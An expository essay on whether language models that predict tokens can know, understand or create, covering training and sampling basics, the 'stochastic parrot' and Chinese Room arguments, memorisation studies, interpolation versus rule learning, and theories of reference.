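# Whether language models that predict text can know, understand or create

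## What language models do, and what it means to ascribe knowledge or understanding to them

A language model is a computer program that estimates which piece of text is likely to come next, given the text so far. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on large models of this kind, and people use them to answer questions, write software, draft stories and, lately, prove theorems. In the seventeenth century, Descartes held that no machine could arrange words into a fitting answer to whatever anyone said to it. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) contrasts his claim with systems that now appear to give such answers. People still dispute whether these systems know things, understand what they read and write, or create anything. The dispute is partly about how the systems work, but a good deal of it is about what "know", "understand" and "create"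 mean.

### Predicting the next token

Language models operate on tokens, which are strings of characters from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A token is often a whole word, but sometimes a fragment of one or a punctuation mark. One common tokenizer cuts "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces the pieces with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291, which are all the model receives (Keller and Eisenmann 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The vocabulary had 50,257 entries in OpenAI's early model GPT-2 and has more than 200,000 in some current models (Pietsch 2026, *Words as Difference Makers*).

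For any sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every entry in the vocabulary:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". After "To be or not to", the token "be" should get a probability close to 1, with the remainder shared among all other tokens. After "My sister lives in", no single token should get a probability that high, and a good model spreads its probability over many place names.

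The model acquires these probabilities in pretraining, without developers writing in rules of grammar or facts about geography. Developers start with a network whose adjustable numbers, called weights, have random values. They run it over text and code, often trillions of words, and at each position compare its probabilities with the token that came next. The text supplies the right answers, so nobody has to label it. The penalty for a prediction, called its loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is measured in bits. A correct token given probability 1/2 has a loss of −log₂(1/2) = 1 bit, and one given probability 1/8 has a loss of 3 bits, so the average over the two is 2 bits. Pretraining aims to lower the average loss across the whole corpus. After each batch of text, a procedure called gradient descent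 works out which small change to each weight would reduce the loss, and adjusts all the weights accordingly.

Greene (2026) explains in *Compression and Intelligence* that if a model's loss on a token is 3 bits, then 3 bits is the least space needed to store that token for someone who has the same model and wants to recover the text exactly. Predicting text well and compressing it well are therefore the same task, which is why OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), can describe modern AI in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as mostly the harnessing of a compressor trained on a very large body of data. Published figures often use natural logarithms instead of bits. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the machine-learning writer Raschka (2026) calculates the loss for the sentence "I really like chocolate" by taking the negative natural log of the probability the model assigned to each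 token in its place, then averaging the results. One bit is about 0.69 of these units. A related measure, perplexity, undoes the logarithm, so an average loss of 2 bits becomes a perplexity of 4, the score of a model that always divides its probability evenly among four candidates.

Nearly all current models use the transformer, a kind of network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. It replaces each token number with a vector, a long list of numbers learned in pretraining, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In every layer, a step called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into each token's vector, giving more weight to the more relevant ones. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, the vector for "bat" may begin with features of both the animal and the piece of sports equipment, and lose the animal features if "baseball" occurred earlier in the text. After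 the last layer, the network converts the final vector into a score for each vocabulary entry, and the scores into probabilities. Much of the evidence about what a model represents comes from reading or changing its activations, the intermediate values in this computation.

To produce text, a program gives the model a prompt, draws one token at random according to the predicted probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. It stops when the model produces a marker for the end of the answer. Because this process, called sampling, is random, one prompt can yield different answers. A setting called temperature, T, controls how strongly the draw favours the more probable tokens. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Suppose three candidates have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. At T = 1 nothing changes. At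 T = 0.5 the program squares them, which gives 1/4, 1/16 and 1/16, and then rescales them to 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. As T approaches zero, the chance of drawing the most probable token approaches 1. Always choosing that token makes dull prose, and Pietsch notes that the most human-like text comes from picking a less probable token now and then.

### From base model to agent

Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text and does little else reliably. Given "What is the capital of Australia?", a base model may continue with "What is the capital of Austria?", because lists of quiz questions are an ordinary kind of text. Developers then use post-training to make the model answer questions. They train it on example dialogues, and then on human rankings of its responses, so that helpful and honest replies become more likely. They also give it tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematics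 problems with a known answer or programs that must pass a test, and reinforce the outputs that succeed. Training on these tasks no longer rewards the model for matching what a person wrote.

This last kind of training produces reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Each step becomes part of the text the model uses to make its next prediction, so the steps work like scratch paper. They let the model solve problems with interdependent stages that it cannot solve in a single pass through the network. It is less clear whether the written steps count as reasoning. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which the logical validity of the steps had surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer was right.

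OpenAI's measurements give some idea of how much each stage contributes. In November 2026 the company published the loss of its base models on a fixed sample of its own code, held back from training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, estimates that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart but had about the same loss. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes from this that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning models. The sample was small and came from one company's code, so the exact figures deserve some caution. Even so, a model can evidently become far more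 capable while hardly improving at predicting text. Pretraining still matters, because on Raschka's account it supplies the knowledge that post-training gives the model access to.

*Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), defines an agent as a language model plus a harness, the ordinary computer code that calls the model, carries out the actions it proposes and feeds back the results. When an agent is asked to repair a faulty program, the model writes a command to run the tests, the harness runs it and adds the error message to the text, and the model proposes a correction. This repeats until the tests pass. Agents complicate the question "does it know?" because "it" may mean the model or the whole system. An agent that looks up a telephone number in its notes file has the number available much as a person with an address book does, though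 the number is not in the model's weights.

### Literal and as-if ascription

To ascribe knowledge to something is to say that it knows. People often ascribe mental states loosely. They say "the thermostat thinks it's cold in here" to explain why the heating came on, without believing that the thermostat has thoughts. This is an as-if ascription, a convenient way of speaking that helps predict what a thing will do. To ascribe a state literally is to claim that the thing really is in that state, and this claim can be false even when the as-if ascription is useful.

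The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the as-if strategy its usual name, the intentional stance. It treats a system as though it had beliefs and desires, to see whether its behaviour becomes predictable. Two recent papers disagree about what follows when this works. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) holds that nothing follows about the system's real nature, and that a claim that the system has real intentions needs independent support. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) takes Dennett's criterion to imply that if talk of beliefs and goals is useful for explaining a system, and perhaps indispensable, that is itself good evidence that the system has them.

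There is no need to say that a thermostat "thinks", because a sentence about a temperature-sensitive switch explains everything it does. No comparably short mechanical explanation exists for a model with hundreds of billions of weights, so describing it as if it thinks is much more useful, which strengthens the argument from usefulness. But the lack of a shorter description may only reflect how little anyone yet understands of the machinery. Philosophers divide along similar lines over belief. Some treat a model's "beliefs" as a useful fiction, while others treat them as literally real wherever they best explain its behaviour.

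Rough definitions of "know", "understand" and "create" are enough to begin with. Knowing a fact means being right about it on some sound basis rather than by luck. Understanding a sentence means grasping how things would be if it were true. Understanding a subject means seeing how its facts are related, well enough to explain them and deal with a new case. Creating means producing something new and of some value.

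In everyday life, people can know, understand or create something without doing the other two. A driver whose mechanic tells her that the head gasket has failed knows that it has failed, even if she has no idea what a head gasket does. A guest who finds a ten-year-old note reading "the spare key is under the blue pot" understands the note but does not know where the key is now. Somebody humming while washing up may invent a tune that the rest of the household wants to hear again, without having learned any fact or being able to say why the tune works. So deciding whether models know things does not settle whether they can understand or create.

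### Performance and competence

Evidence that a language model knows or understands something, in any sense, usually starts with a test, but cognitive scientists have long warned against inferring competence too directly from performance. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets the standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats may pass an exam without being competent, and a well-prepared student may fail it by panicking.

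Language models provide examples of both cases. BERT, which Google released in 2018, did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. It turned out to rely on a shortcut, which *Representation in large language models* (2025) uses as an example of good results without the deeper ability. BERT treated the second sentence as following from the first whenever all its words appeared in the first. By that rule, "the lawyer thanked the judge" implies "the judge thanked the lawyer". The shortcut produced good scores because the tests rarely included pairs on which it fails.

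The opposite case is a model that miscounts the letter "p" in "unhappiness". It received the numbers 359, 71 and 66291 rather than letters. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) traces such failures to the conversion of characters into tokens and denies that they reveal a cognitive limitation. That seems right, but the excuse has to be argued for each failure separately, or no failure would ever count against a model. Millière and Rathkopf complain of a bias against models. They say psychologists use the distinction to explain away both successes and failures in people, while researchers who study language models almost always use it to explain away successes.

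A model's success on a test can mislead if the answers, or close variants of them, were in its training data. This is called contamination. Keller and Eisenmann report that when GPT-4 reached human level on a collection of published tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs, critics objected that the tests had probably been part of its training text. Contamination does not show that a model lacks an ability. A pupil who saw an algebra exam in advance may still be good at algebra, but the exam result is no longer evidence of it. Contamination is a problem when a test is supposed to show that a model can work something out, but not when the test is of factual recall. A model that names the capital of Australia must have got the answer from its training text, just as people get it from an atlas.

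### How things stand in late 2026

Models now produce proofs that nobody had written before, which contamination cannot explain. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, a month after OpenAI released AI solutions to hundreds of other open problems. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the two organisations behind the proof-checking software declared "full confidence" in the result within a day.

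People agree that the theorem is proved but disagree about what the proof shows about the machine. The mathematician Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to remember the proof as the moment when AI overtook humans in arguably the hardest of mental pursuits. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof ought to be intelligible and give people insight, and that this one is not intelligible and gives no insight. For now, mathematicians are in the same position as the driver with the failed gasket. "We don't even know why the theorem is true", said Kevin Buzzard, a leading advocate of computer-checked proof, quoted in McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026). The field is also "deeply divided" on whether models understand even ordinary language, according to van Duijn and colleagues.

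## The argument that a system trained to predict words does nothing more

Many people who doubt that language models know or understand anything start from how developers make them. The writer Harper holds that AI systems write by making "statistically informed guesses about which lexical item is likely to follow another", a view that The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* attacks as a poor account of how they work. David Leslie, whom Keller and Eisenmann quote, draws a philosophical conclusion from the same starting point. Models "stitch together vectorized symbol strings" according to how probably the strings occur together, and therefore, he thinks, lack the basic capacities for meaning. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

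1. Developers train a language model only to predict the next token.
2. Predicting the next token is therefore all that the model does.
3. Nothing that only predicts tokens knows or understands anything.
4. So language models do not know or understand anything.

The conclusion follows from the three premises, but "predicts tokens" can describe either what a model puts out or what happens inside it. "Only marks boxes" fully describes the output of someone sitting a multiple-choice chemistry exam, but leaves open whether she is guessing, recalling a stolen answer key or working out the chemistry. If "only predicts tokens" describes output in this way, premise 2 is true of every language model, but there is no reason to believe premise 3. If it means that a model contains only records of which words tend to follow which, premise 3 becomes plausible. Premise 2 is then a claim about the inside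 of the model, which has to be checked by examining it.

### Shanahan's version

*Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) makes the argument more carefully. Suppose someone prompts a model with "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and it produces "Neil Armstrong". Shanahan holds that, in an important sense, the person has asked which words are most likely to come next, given the statistics of a vast body of public text, and not who first walked on the Moon. The model completes "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star" in the same way, and a prompt about where Frodo Baggins went after the destruction of the ring with "the Shire". The model's task is the same in every case, even though to a reader "Neil Armstrong" is a fact about the physical world, "the Shire" is a fact about a novel, and "little star" is hardly a fact at all.

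Shanahan adds that knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. If they were the same, knowing that "little" follows "Twinkle twinkle" would be knowing that twinkle twinkle little, which makes no sense. He is right, but it doesn't follow that whatever has the first kind of knowledge lacks the second. A geography teacher can predict "Burundi" because she knows where Burundi is. Premise 2 assumes that nothing comparable happens in a model.

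Much of Shanahan's paper depends on separating the bare model, meaning the network and its weights, from the larger system around it. Even a simple chatbot of 2022 included code to manage turn-taking and a hidden opening text introducing what followed as a dialogue with a knowledgeable assistant. Shanahan thinks crediting the bare model with beliefs is a category mistake. Crediting the whole system with them at least makes sense in his view, but he thinks a simple question-answering system has none, because it cannot check its sentences against the world or other speakers and revise them. Talk of belief would be more compelling, he thinks, for a system that regularly consulted Wikipedia and corrected itself, or for one that formed hypotheses about a picture, checked them and learned from its errors. He also discusses SayCan, a robot in which a language model proposed actions, such as finding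 a sponge, and a separate module used the robot's sensors to estimate which were feasible. He was still cautious about crediting it with beliefs, because its use of language was very limited.

His objection therefore weakens gradually as a system gains ways to detect its own errors. An agent that runs a program's tests, reads the error message and repairs the code has more ways to do this than any system he discussed in 2022.

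Shanahan was less flexible about the bare model. He accepted that training might produce unexpected internal mechanisms, but held that these could not in themselves be sensitive to whether a sentence is true. That claim now looks too strong. Keller and Eisenmann report an experiment by Bürger and colleagues (2024), who fed true and false statements to a small model, Llama-3-8B, and trained a simple classifier on its activations. The classifier then distinguished true from false in new, unambiguous statements with 94 per cent accuracy. Something inside the model therefore varied with truth, at least for plain statements of fact. Shanahan could reply that it varied with what the training texts treat as true, and the experiment does not exclude this, but even then the model would contain much more than a record of which words follow which.

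Shanahan says in the paper that systems built on language models might in principle deserve to be described as having beliefs, though readers have often taken him to be arguing that the models never can. When he asks whether something "really" knows, he means only whether people would still want to use the word after learning how the thing works. He rejected the reductionist reading in a later note, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024). He advised using words like "knows" and "believes" sparingly, because models had become so convincing that loose use of these words was no longer harmless. Bender and Inie (2026) are stricter. In *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, they recommend describing a system by what people build it or use it to do, and dropping metaphors of cognition altogether.

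### The stochastic parrot

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) gave the sceptical view its best-known label, "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means governed by chance), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. Most of the paper is about other matters, including the environmental harm and financial cost of ever larger models and the prejudices in text collected from the internet. In a passage on why machine text seems coherent, they describe a language model as "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms", guided by probabilities and "without any reference to meaning". They argue that readers supply the coherence, because people cannot help interpreting language they see.

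According to the passage, no intention to communicate, model of the world, or model of the reader's state of mind lies behind the text, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Salvaggio (2026), who goes through the definition line by line and largely defends it, sees an easy rebuttal in the fact that much of the internet consists of people sharing thoughts with readers. He replies that the data preserve the form of such writing but not the intention behind it. He has the most trouble with the claim that there is no model of the reader, because companies now use human feedback to fit a model's text to an imagined reader. This is a good objection, because when raters reward replies that suit the person asking, a model gets higher rewards if its activations carry information about what that person knows and wants.

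Mitchell (2026), who co-wrote the paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", explains the phrase in *No, “AI” is not a Stochastic Parrot*. She writes that it was meant to name an "error in logic", in which people associate fluent language with intelligence, notice that models are fluent, and so credit the models with intelligence. This is a sound warning about evidence, and BERT's success by matching words illustrates it well. But someone who accepts the warning can still think that models understand, provided they have grounds other than the models' fluency.

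Bender made a much stronger claim in a lecture at Harvey Mudd College. According to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, she said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared asking one to consulting a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers. Taken literally, this is false, because luck can't explain the gold-medal scores that models reached at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. She may mean that pretraining rewards probable sentences, so a model produces a true one only when the probable sentence happens to be true. That is a fair point about a base model's training objective, but the overlap between probable and true sentences is systematic. People who write about capital cities mostly get them right, so a model that predicts their sentences well will mostly get them right too.

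A common retort is that people also repeat what they have heard, so everyone is a stochastic parrot. In WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us*, Bender answers that people reuse phrases because the phrases mean something to them, and that they do so to communicate. She is right to reject this weak retort, but her answer concerns the purpose of speech, and a hermit who wishes to tell nobody anything may still know a great deal. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* attributes the phrase's persistence to this kind of shift: people use it for several separate claims, so refuting one leaves it in use for the others. Bender's argument about an octopus that listens in on a telegraph cable, and Searle's older Chinese Room, concern another question, whether text alone can give words meaning.

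### Training for more than prediction

Premise 1 fits the original GPT-3 of 2020 but no current chatbot, because current chatbots have also had post-training. In 2022 Shanahan considered post-training on human preferences and thought that it changed little. He imagines a divisive politician called Boris Frump. Given "Boris Frump is a", a base model might be equally likely to continue with high praise or a crude insult. After training on the ratings of people told to favour neutral answers, it continues with "well-known politician". On Shanahan's account, the user is now asking for words that are likely to come next and that raters would approve of, and the model still represents the distribution of human text, slightly skewed.

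This was a reasonable description of preference training. It fits training on checkable tasks badly, because there the model is rewarded for correct outputs, whether or not any rater would have liked them. A defender can say that the model now "predicts" whatever text the checker would pass, but predicting that text requires getting the mathematics right. If "only predicts tokens" covers this too, premise 3 becomes very hard to believe.

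The argument still holds for base models, which covers much of the original worry, since models get most of their factual knowledge from pretraining. It then depends on premise 2, which Shanahan himself gives a reason to doubt. He imagines building a language model without any pretraining, by having an astronomical number of raters approve or reject random strings of tokens over geological ages. Fragments such as "the cat" would become common first, then phrases, and eventually whole sentences, until the result matched an ordinary model. He concludes that the nature of the finished product matters more than the process that made it, whereas premise 2 infers the product's nature from that process.

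### From the objective to the machinery

Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that, because developers pretrain models to reduce prediction error, models only predict tokens and so cannot have sophisticated abilities such as reasoning. This inference leaves out post-training. It also treats the training objective as a complete description of what the system does, which is a mistake even for base models.

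The usual comparison is with evolution. Natural selection favours only traits that lead to more descendants, yet it has produced animals that defend territories and form friendships, and humans who do algebra and use contraception. Nobody infers from this simple criterion that people merely reproduce. Keller and Eisenmann use the comparison to argue that a simple objective can give rise to complicated subsidiary ones. They are right that it can, but the comparison does not show that this has happened in any given model, since natural selection also produced organisms as simple as bacteria.

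Arithmetic better illustrates why accurate prediction might need complicated machinery. Suppose a document contains two ten-digit numbers with a plus sign between them and an equals sign after them, and a model has to predict the digits that follow. There are 9 × 10⁹ ten-digit numbers, so there are about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs to add. Even if a training corpus of ten trillion tokens contained only such sums, at one token each, it would cover about one pair in eight million. Almost every sum the model could be given would be missing from its training data.

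A model that cannot add has to spread its probability over ten possible digits at nearly every place in the answer. Its loss is then log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, per digit and more than 30 bits for the whole sum, while a model that can add has almost no loss. Column addition needs only the results for 10 × 10 pairs of digits, with and without a carry, so the same table of 200 entries works at every place. Changes to the weights that bring a network closer to adding will lower its loss, and gradient descent works by making changes that lower the loss.

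A particular model may not learn a general method of addition. Long sums are rare in ordinary text, so learning to do them reduces its average prediction error very little. The tokenizer also makes addition harder to learn. For example, GPT-3 received 940 as one token but 941 as two, "9" and "41". Still, the example of addition shows that training a model only to predict text is no reason to expect it merely to store past text, because stored text predicts some texts badly.

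Studies of a model's internal computation sometimes find that it extends well beyond the next word. Keller and Eisenmann describe research by Ameisen and colleagues (2025) in which a model writing verse had determined the rhyme pattern and candidate rhyming words before it produced the first word of a new line. The model still produced one token at a time, but part of the computation behind each token concerned a word several tokens ahead.

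### Blockhead and the limits of memory

Perhaps models need less machinery than this suggests, because they have memorised so much. Ned Block described the extreme case in a 1981 thought experiment, which Millière and Buckner (2024) contrast with their own view in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*. A huge team works out in advance a sensible reply to anything a judge might type at any point in a conversation. The machine, now known as Blockhead, finds the conversation so far in a table and prints the reply stored beside it. Its conversation would be indistinguishable from an intelligent adult's. Most philosophers agree that it would not be intelligent, and many conclude, as Block did, that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself. If language models worked like this, premise 3 would be true of them.

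Language models cannot work like Blockhead, Ned Block's imagined machine that looks up its replies in a table of sensible conversations, because the table would be too big. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, different texts 100 tokens long, which is the length of a short paragraph. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Leaving out the gibberish hardly helps, because even if only ten tokens made sense at each position, there would still be 10¹⁰⁰ texts. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights holds 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, far too few to store them. Blockhead still proves that good behaviour does not logically guarantee intelligence, but it is useless as a guess about how any real machine keeps up a long and sensible conversation.

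A model might do something similar, however, by storing many passages and returning whichever fits best. Millière and Buckner take this possibility seriously, citing experiments in which deep networks learned randomly assigned labels for millions of examples. The labels followed no pattern, so the networks could only memorize them. Millière and Buckner propose treating lookup as the null hypothesis, the explanation to assume until evidence rules it out, much as psychologists who study animals consider reflexes and simple conditioning before crediting an animal with thought.

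The evidence rules out memorisation as a general account of how language models predict text. Morris and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model can memorise by training small transformers on random strings. These strings contain no patterns, so a model could predict their contents only if it had stored them. The models' capacity was about 3.6 bits per weight. Meta trained the largest Llama 2 model, which has 70 billion weights, on 2 trillion tokens. If the figure holds at that size, the model can store about 2.5 × 10¹¹ bits, or an eighth of a bit per training token. At 3 bits per token, a plausible rate for well-compressed text, its full capacity would hold roughly 4 per cent of the corpus.

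Carlini and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, the beginnings of passages from its training data, and estimated that it could continue at least 1 per cent of that data word for word. The share was higher for larger models and for passages that occurred many times in the data. The New York Times has documented long extracts copied from its articles in its lawsuit against OpenAI. So some of what models produce is recitation, and a striking answer to a well-known question may well be recitation too. But models also produce text that occurs nowhere in their training data, and they can store only a small part of that data.

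### Working between the examples

A sceptic can grant all of this and still hold that models succeed only on cases close to those in their training data. Millière and Buckner regard this as a more sophisticated position than the claim that models merely memorise. In statistical terms, the sceptic holds that language models interpolate reliably but extrapolate poorly. Interpolation means predicting in a region that the training examples cover well, and extrapolation means predicting where they give little or no support.

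Suppose a system has seen the squares of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and estimates the square of any other number by averaging the squares of the two nearest numbers it has seen. For 2.5 it gives 6.5, when the right answer is 6.25. For 10 it averages 9 and 16 and gives 12.5, when the right answer is 100. A system that multiplies the number by itself gets both right. The two systems would look about equally good if tested only on numbers between 1 and 4.

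A system that only interpolates between its training examples can pass many standard tests of AI. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, separates several things that researchers call generalisation. The most common is good performance on held-out data, which developers set aside before training. A model that passes has not simply memorised the answers, but it may only be interpolating, because the held-out examples usually come from the same source as the training examples and resemble them. Sceptics also point out that models which score well often fail after superficial changes to the wording or structure of a task, though a change in wording should not affect a system that had grasped the structure.

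To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to know what the training data contained and then test the model on cases that differ from it in a chosen respect. Millière and Buckner cite a study in which Ahuja and colleagues (2025) did this for grammar, training models only on sentences in which the verb came directly after its subject. In those sentences, "the verb agrees with its subject" and "the verb agrees with the word before it" give the same verb form. They give different forms in "The keys to the cabinet are", where the nearest noun is singular. The models still made the verb agree with its subject when many words stood between the two, so they had learned the grammatical rule even though the simpler one also fitted all their training data.

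Another method is to look for the rule inside the network. Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a very small transformer to add on a clock face with 113 hours, where 112 plus 3 makes 2. They showed it 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got those right and nearly all the others wrong, as a machine relying on memory would. Much later in training, its accuracy on sums it had never seen rose to nearly 100 per cent. The researchers found that it was converting the numbers into rotations around a circle and combining the angles by trigonometry, a method nobody had taught it. This is a very clear case of a learned rule, but the network did nothing except add. In large models, researchers have found such rules only piece by piece. One well-known example is a model of the board game Othello that keeps track of the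 position on the board. Tests on altered versions of familiar tasks give mixed results.

The distinction is also less firm than it looks, because whether a new case lies near the old ones depends on how one measures nearness. Shanahan gives a model the lines "brink, brank -> brunk" and "spliffy, splaffy -> spluffy", followed by "crick, crack ->", and the likeliest continuation is "cruck". He calls this pattern completion, and in one sense "crick" does lie between the examples. But the pattern is the rule "replace the vowel with u", so completing it correctly amounts to following that rule. Similarly, a twenty-digit sum is far from every ten-digit sum in length but very close to them if one compares columns. The more abstract the features by which a model compares cases, the less interpolating differs from applying a general principle. A sceptic can count Claude's part in the November 2026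 proof of the Riemann hypothesis as interpolation only by using a very abstract measure of nearness.

That weakens premise 3 as well. In their 2024 survey, Millière and Buckner note that empiricist philosophers, including Hume, thought flexibly copying abstract patterns from past experience could be a basis for intelligence and even creativity. If Hume was right, showing that models only recombine such patterns would not prove that they understand nothing. The sceptic would also have to say what else people do when they understand something.

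## Whether text alone can give words meaning

People connect words with things. A child learns "apple" while holding and biting apples, whereas in a language model's training text the word appears only among other words. A sceptic could therefore say that none of the model's words are about anything, even if the model generalised well enough to follow every pattern in English in cases far from its training data.

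The claim that a model's output has meaning is different from the claim that the model means something by it, and both are different from the claim that the model understands it. A photocopy of a love letter has meaning, but the photocopier means nothing by it and understands nothing. Someone who reads the letter over the recipient's shoulder understands it without meaning anything by it. When philosophers argue for one of these claims, readers often think they are arguing for another. Van Duijn and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of language processing researchers, about half of whom agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

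### The Chinese Room

The philosopher John Searle (1980) made the best-known argument against machine understanding in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. He imagines a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a stock of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside push in slips of paper with Chinese writing. The man finds the shapes in the rulebook, copies out the shapes it specifies and pushes them back. He doesn't know that the slips contain questions and that he is returning answers, but the answers are so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker. He still understands no Chinese. Searle argues that a computer following the same rules has nothing the man lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese either.

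Searle later set out the premises of his argument. A program works on symbols purely by their form, or syntax. Minds have contents, or semantics, because thoughts are about things. Syntax is not enough for semantics. He concluded that running a program is not enough for having a mind. The story of the room supports the third premise, which is the one most critics attack. His conclusion concerns only understanding. The room still produces good Chinese, and someone who asked it the way to the station could follow the answer and catch a train.

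According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and paper, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system and still not know which characters meant "hamburger". This answer assumes that the man would be aware of any understanding that went on inside him. Defenders of the systems reply deny this, and the thought experiment alone cannot settle the disagreement. They argue that by memorising the rules he may have set up a second system in his head, to which he has no more access than to the processes that keep him upright when he walks.

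In the robot reply, the program runs in a robot with cameras and arms, so that it can connect the word "hamburger" with hamburgers. Searle responds by imagining the man inside the robot. Some of the slips now come from the camera, and some of his replies move the arms, but he still sees only shapes. Searle adds that anyone who makes this reply has conceded that shuffling symbols is not enough for understanding. If they are right, his objection applies to a model trained only on text, whether or not a robot could understand.

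Searle was writing about programs with hand-written rules. Nobody writes the rules of a language model, but running one is still arithmetic that a person could do by hand. A model with 70 billion weights needs roughly 140 billion multiplications and additions for each token, which would take them about 4,400 years at one step a second. If working on symbols by their form is never enough for understanding, this arithmetic isn't enough either. Searle made the same point about neural networks in 1990, replacing the room with a gym full of people who pass signals to one another.

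The logic therefore still applies, but the story becomes less persuasive, because it is hard to have reliable intuitions about a man who needs thousands of years to write half a word. The origin of the rules matters too. If experts in Chinese wrote the rulebook, it is natural to say that all the understanding was theirs. A trained network's rules, by contrast, come from a huge body of text that people wrote to talk about the world. Searle doesn't address whether rules with that origin keep any connection to the world, because he tells the story from the position of a man who sees only shapes.

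### The octopus and the dictionary

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller make a similar argument about language models specifically. They imagine two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, who chat by telegraph over an undersea cable. A very clever octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. Later it cuts the cable and answers one of the castaways itself. It handles small talk well. Then a bear chases the castaway, who telegraphs that she has only some sticks and asks what to do. The octopus has never come across a bear or a stick, and Bender and Koller predict that it will have nothing useful to say.

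Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker uses it to communicate, and understanding as working out what the speaker wanted to communicate. Because speakers usually communicate about things outside language, they conclude that a system given only expressions can never learn what those expressions mean.

The prediction that the octopus would fail has not held up for language models. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that models often give plausible answers to such questions, including Bender and Koller's question about how to build a catapult for coconuts. Part of the reason must be that a model's training text includes advice on bears from people who have met them, whereas the octopus overheard only two people. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore strengthen the story by supposing that the castaways never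 notice the switch. The octopus then passes every test that anyone can set by telegraph. Its behaviour no longer supports the sceptical conclusion, which now depends entirely on the premise that nobody can learn from text alone how words are related to what they are about.

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave the classic argument for that premise, calling it the symbol grounding problem. Someone who knows no language could not learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese, he argued, because each definition leads only to more words that need defining, never to the things they refer to. A codebreaker might manage it, but only because she already knows a language whose words she can connect with things.

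Harnad asked how symbols inside a machine could mean something without a person to interpret them, which is a different question from whether the machine understands. As a solution, he proposed that a system could tie its basic symbols to what its senses detect and build the others out of them. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that this only ties symbols to internal sensory states and leaves open how those states come to be about anything. They distinguish five things that researchers call grounding, among them links between words and sensory experience, links among words, and the agreement that two speakers reach in conversation. In their view, only reference, the relation between a representation and the thing it stands for, takes a system beyond symbols defined by other symbols. Whether a text-only model can have reference depends on what makes any word refer to anything.

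### Words with a history

Many philosophers think that a word's history largely determines what it refers to. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply this view, called externalism, to language models. They imagine Luke, who has never heard of the mathematician Peano until he reads one sentence saying that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete, which Gödel actually proved. Luke texts the news to a friend. He has told the friend something false about Peano, so his word "Peano" refers to Peano, even though his only substantial belief about the man fits Gödel. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in sand, they would have said nothing about anyone. Luke's word differs from the ants' marks because it belongs to a chain of use that runs back through other speakers to Peano.

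The same holds for ordinary nouns. Many people cannot tell an elm from a beech, but if one of them calls an elm a beech, she is wrong, because her word "beech" refers to the trees that experts call beeches. In Hilary Putnam's thought experiment of Twin Earth, a distant planet has a liquid that looks and tastes exactly like water but has a different chemical make-up. Before anyone on either planet knows any chemistry, people on both have the same thoughts about what they call "water". Their words still refer to different liquids, because each community has been in contact with a different one.

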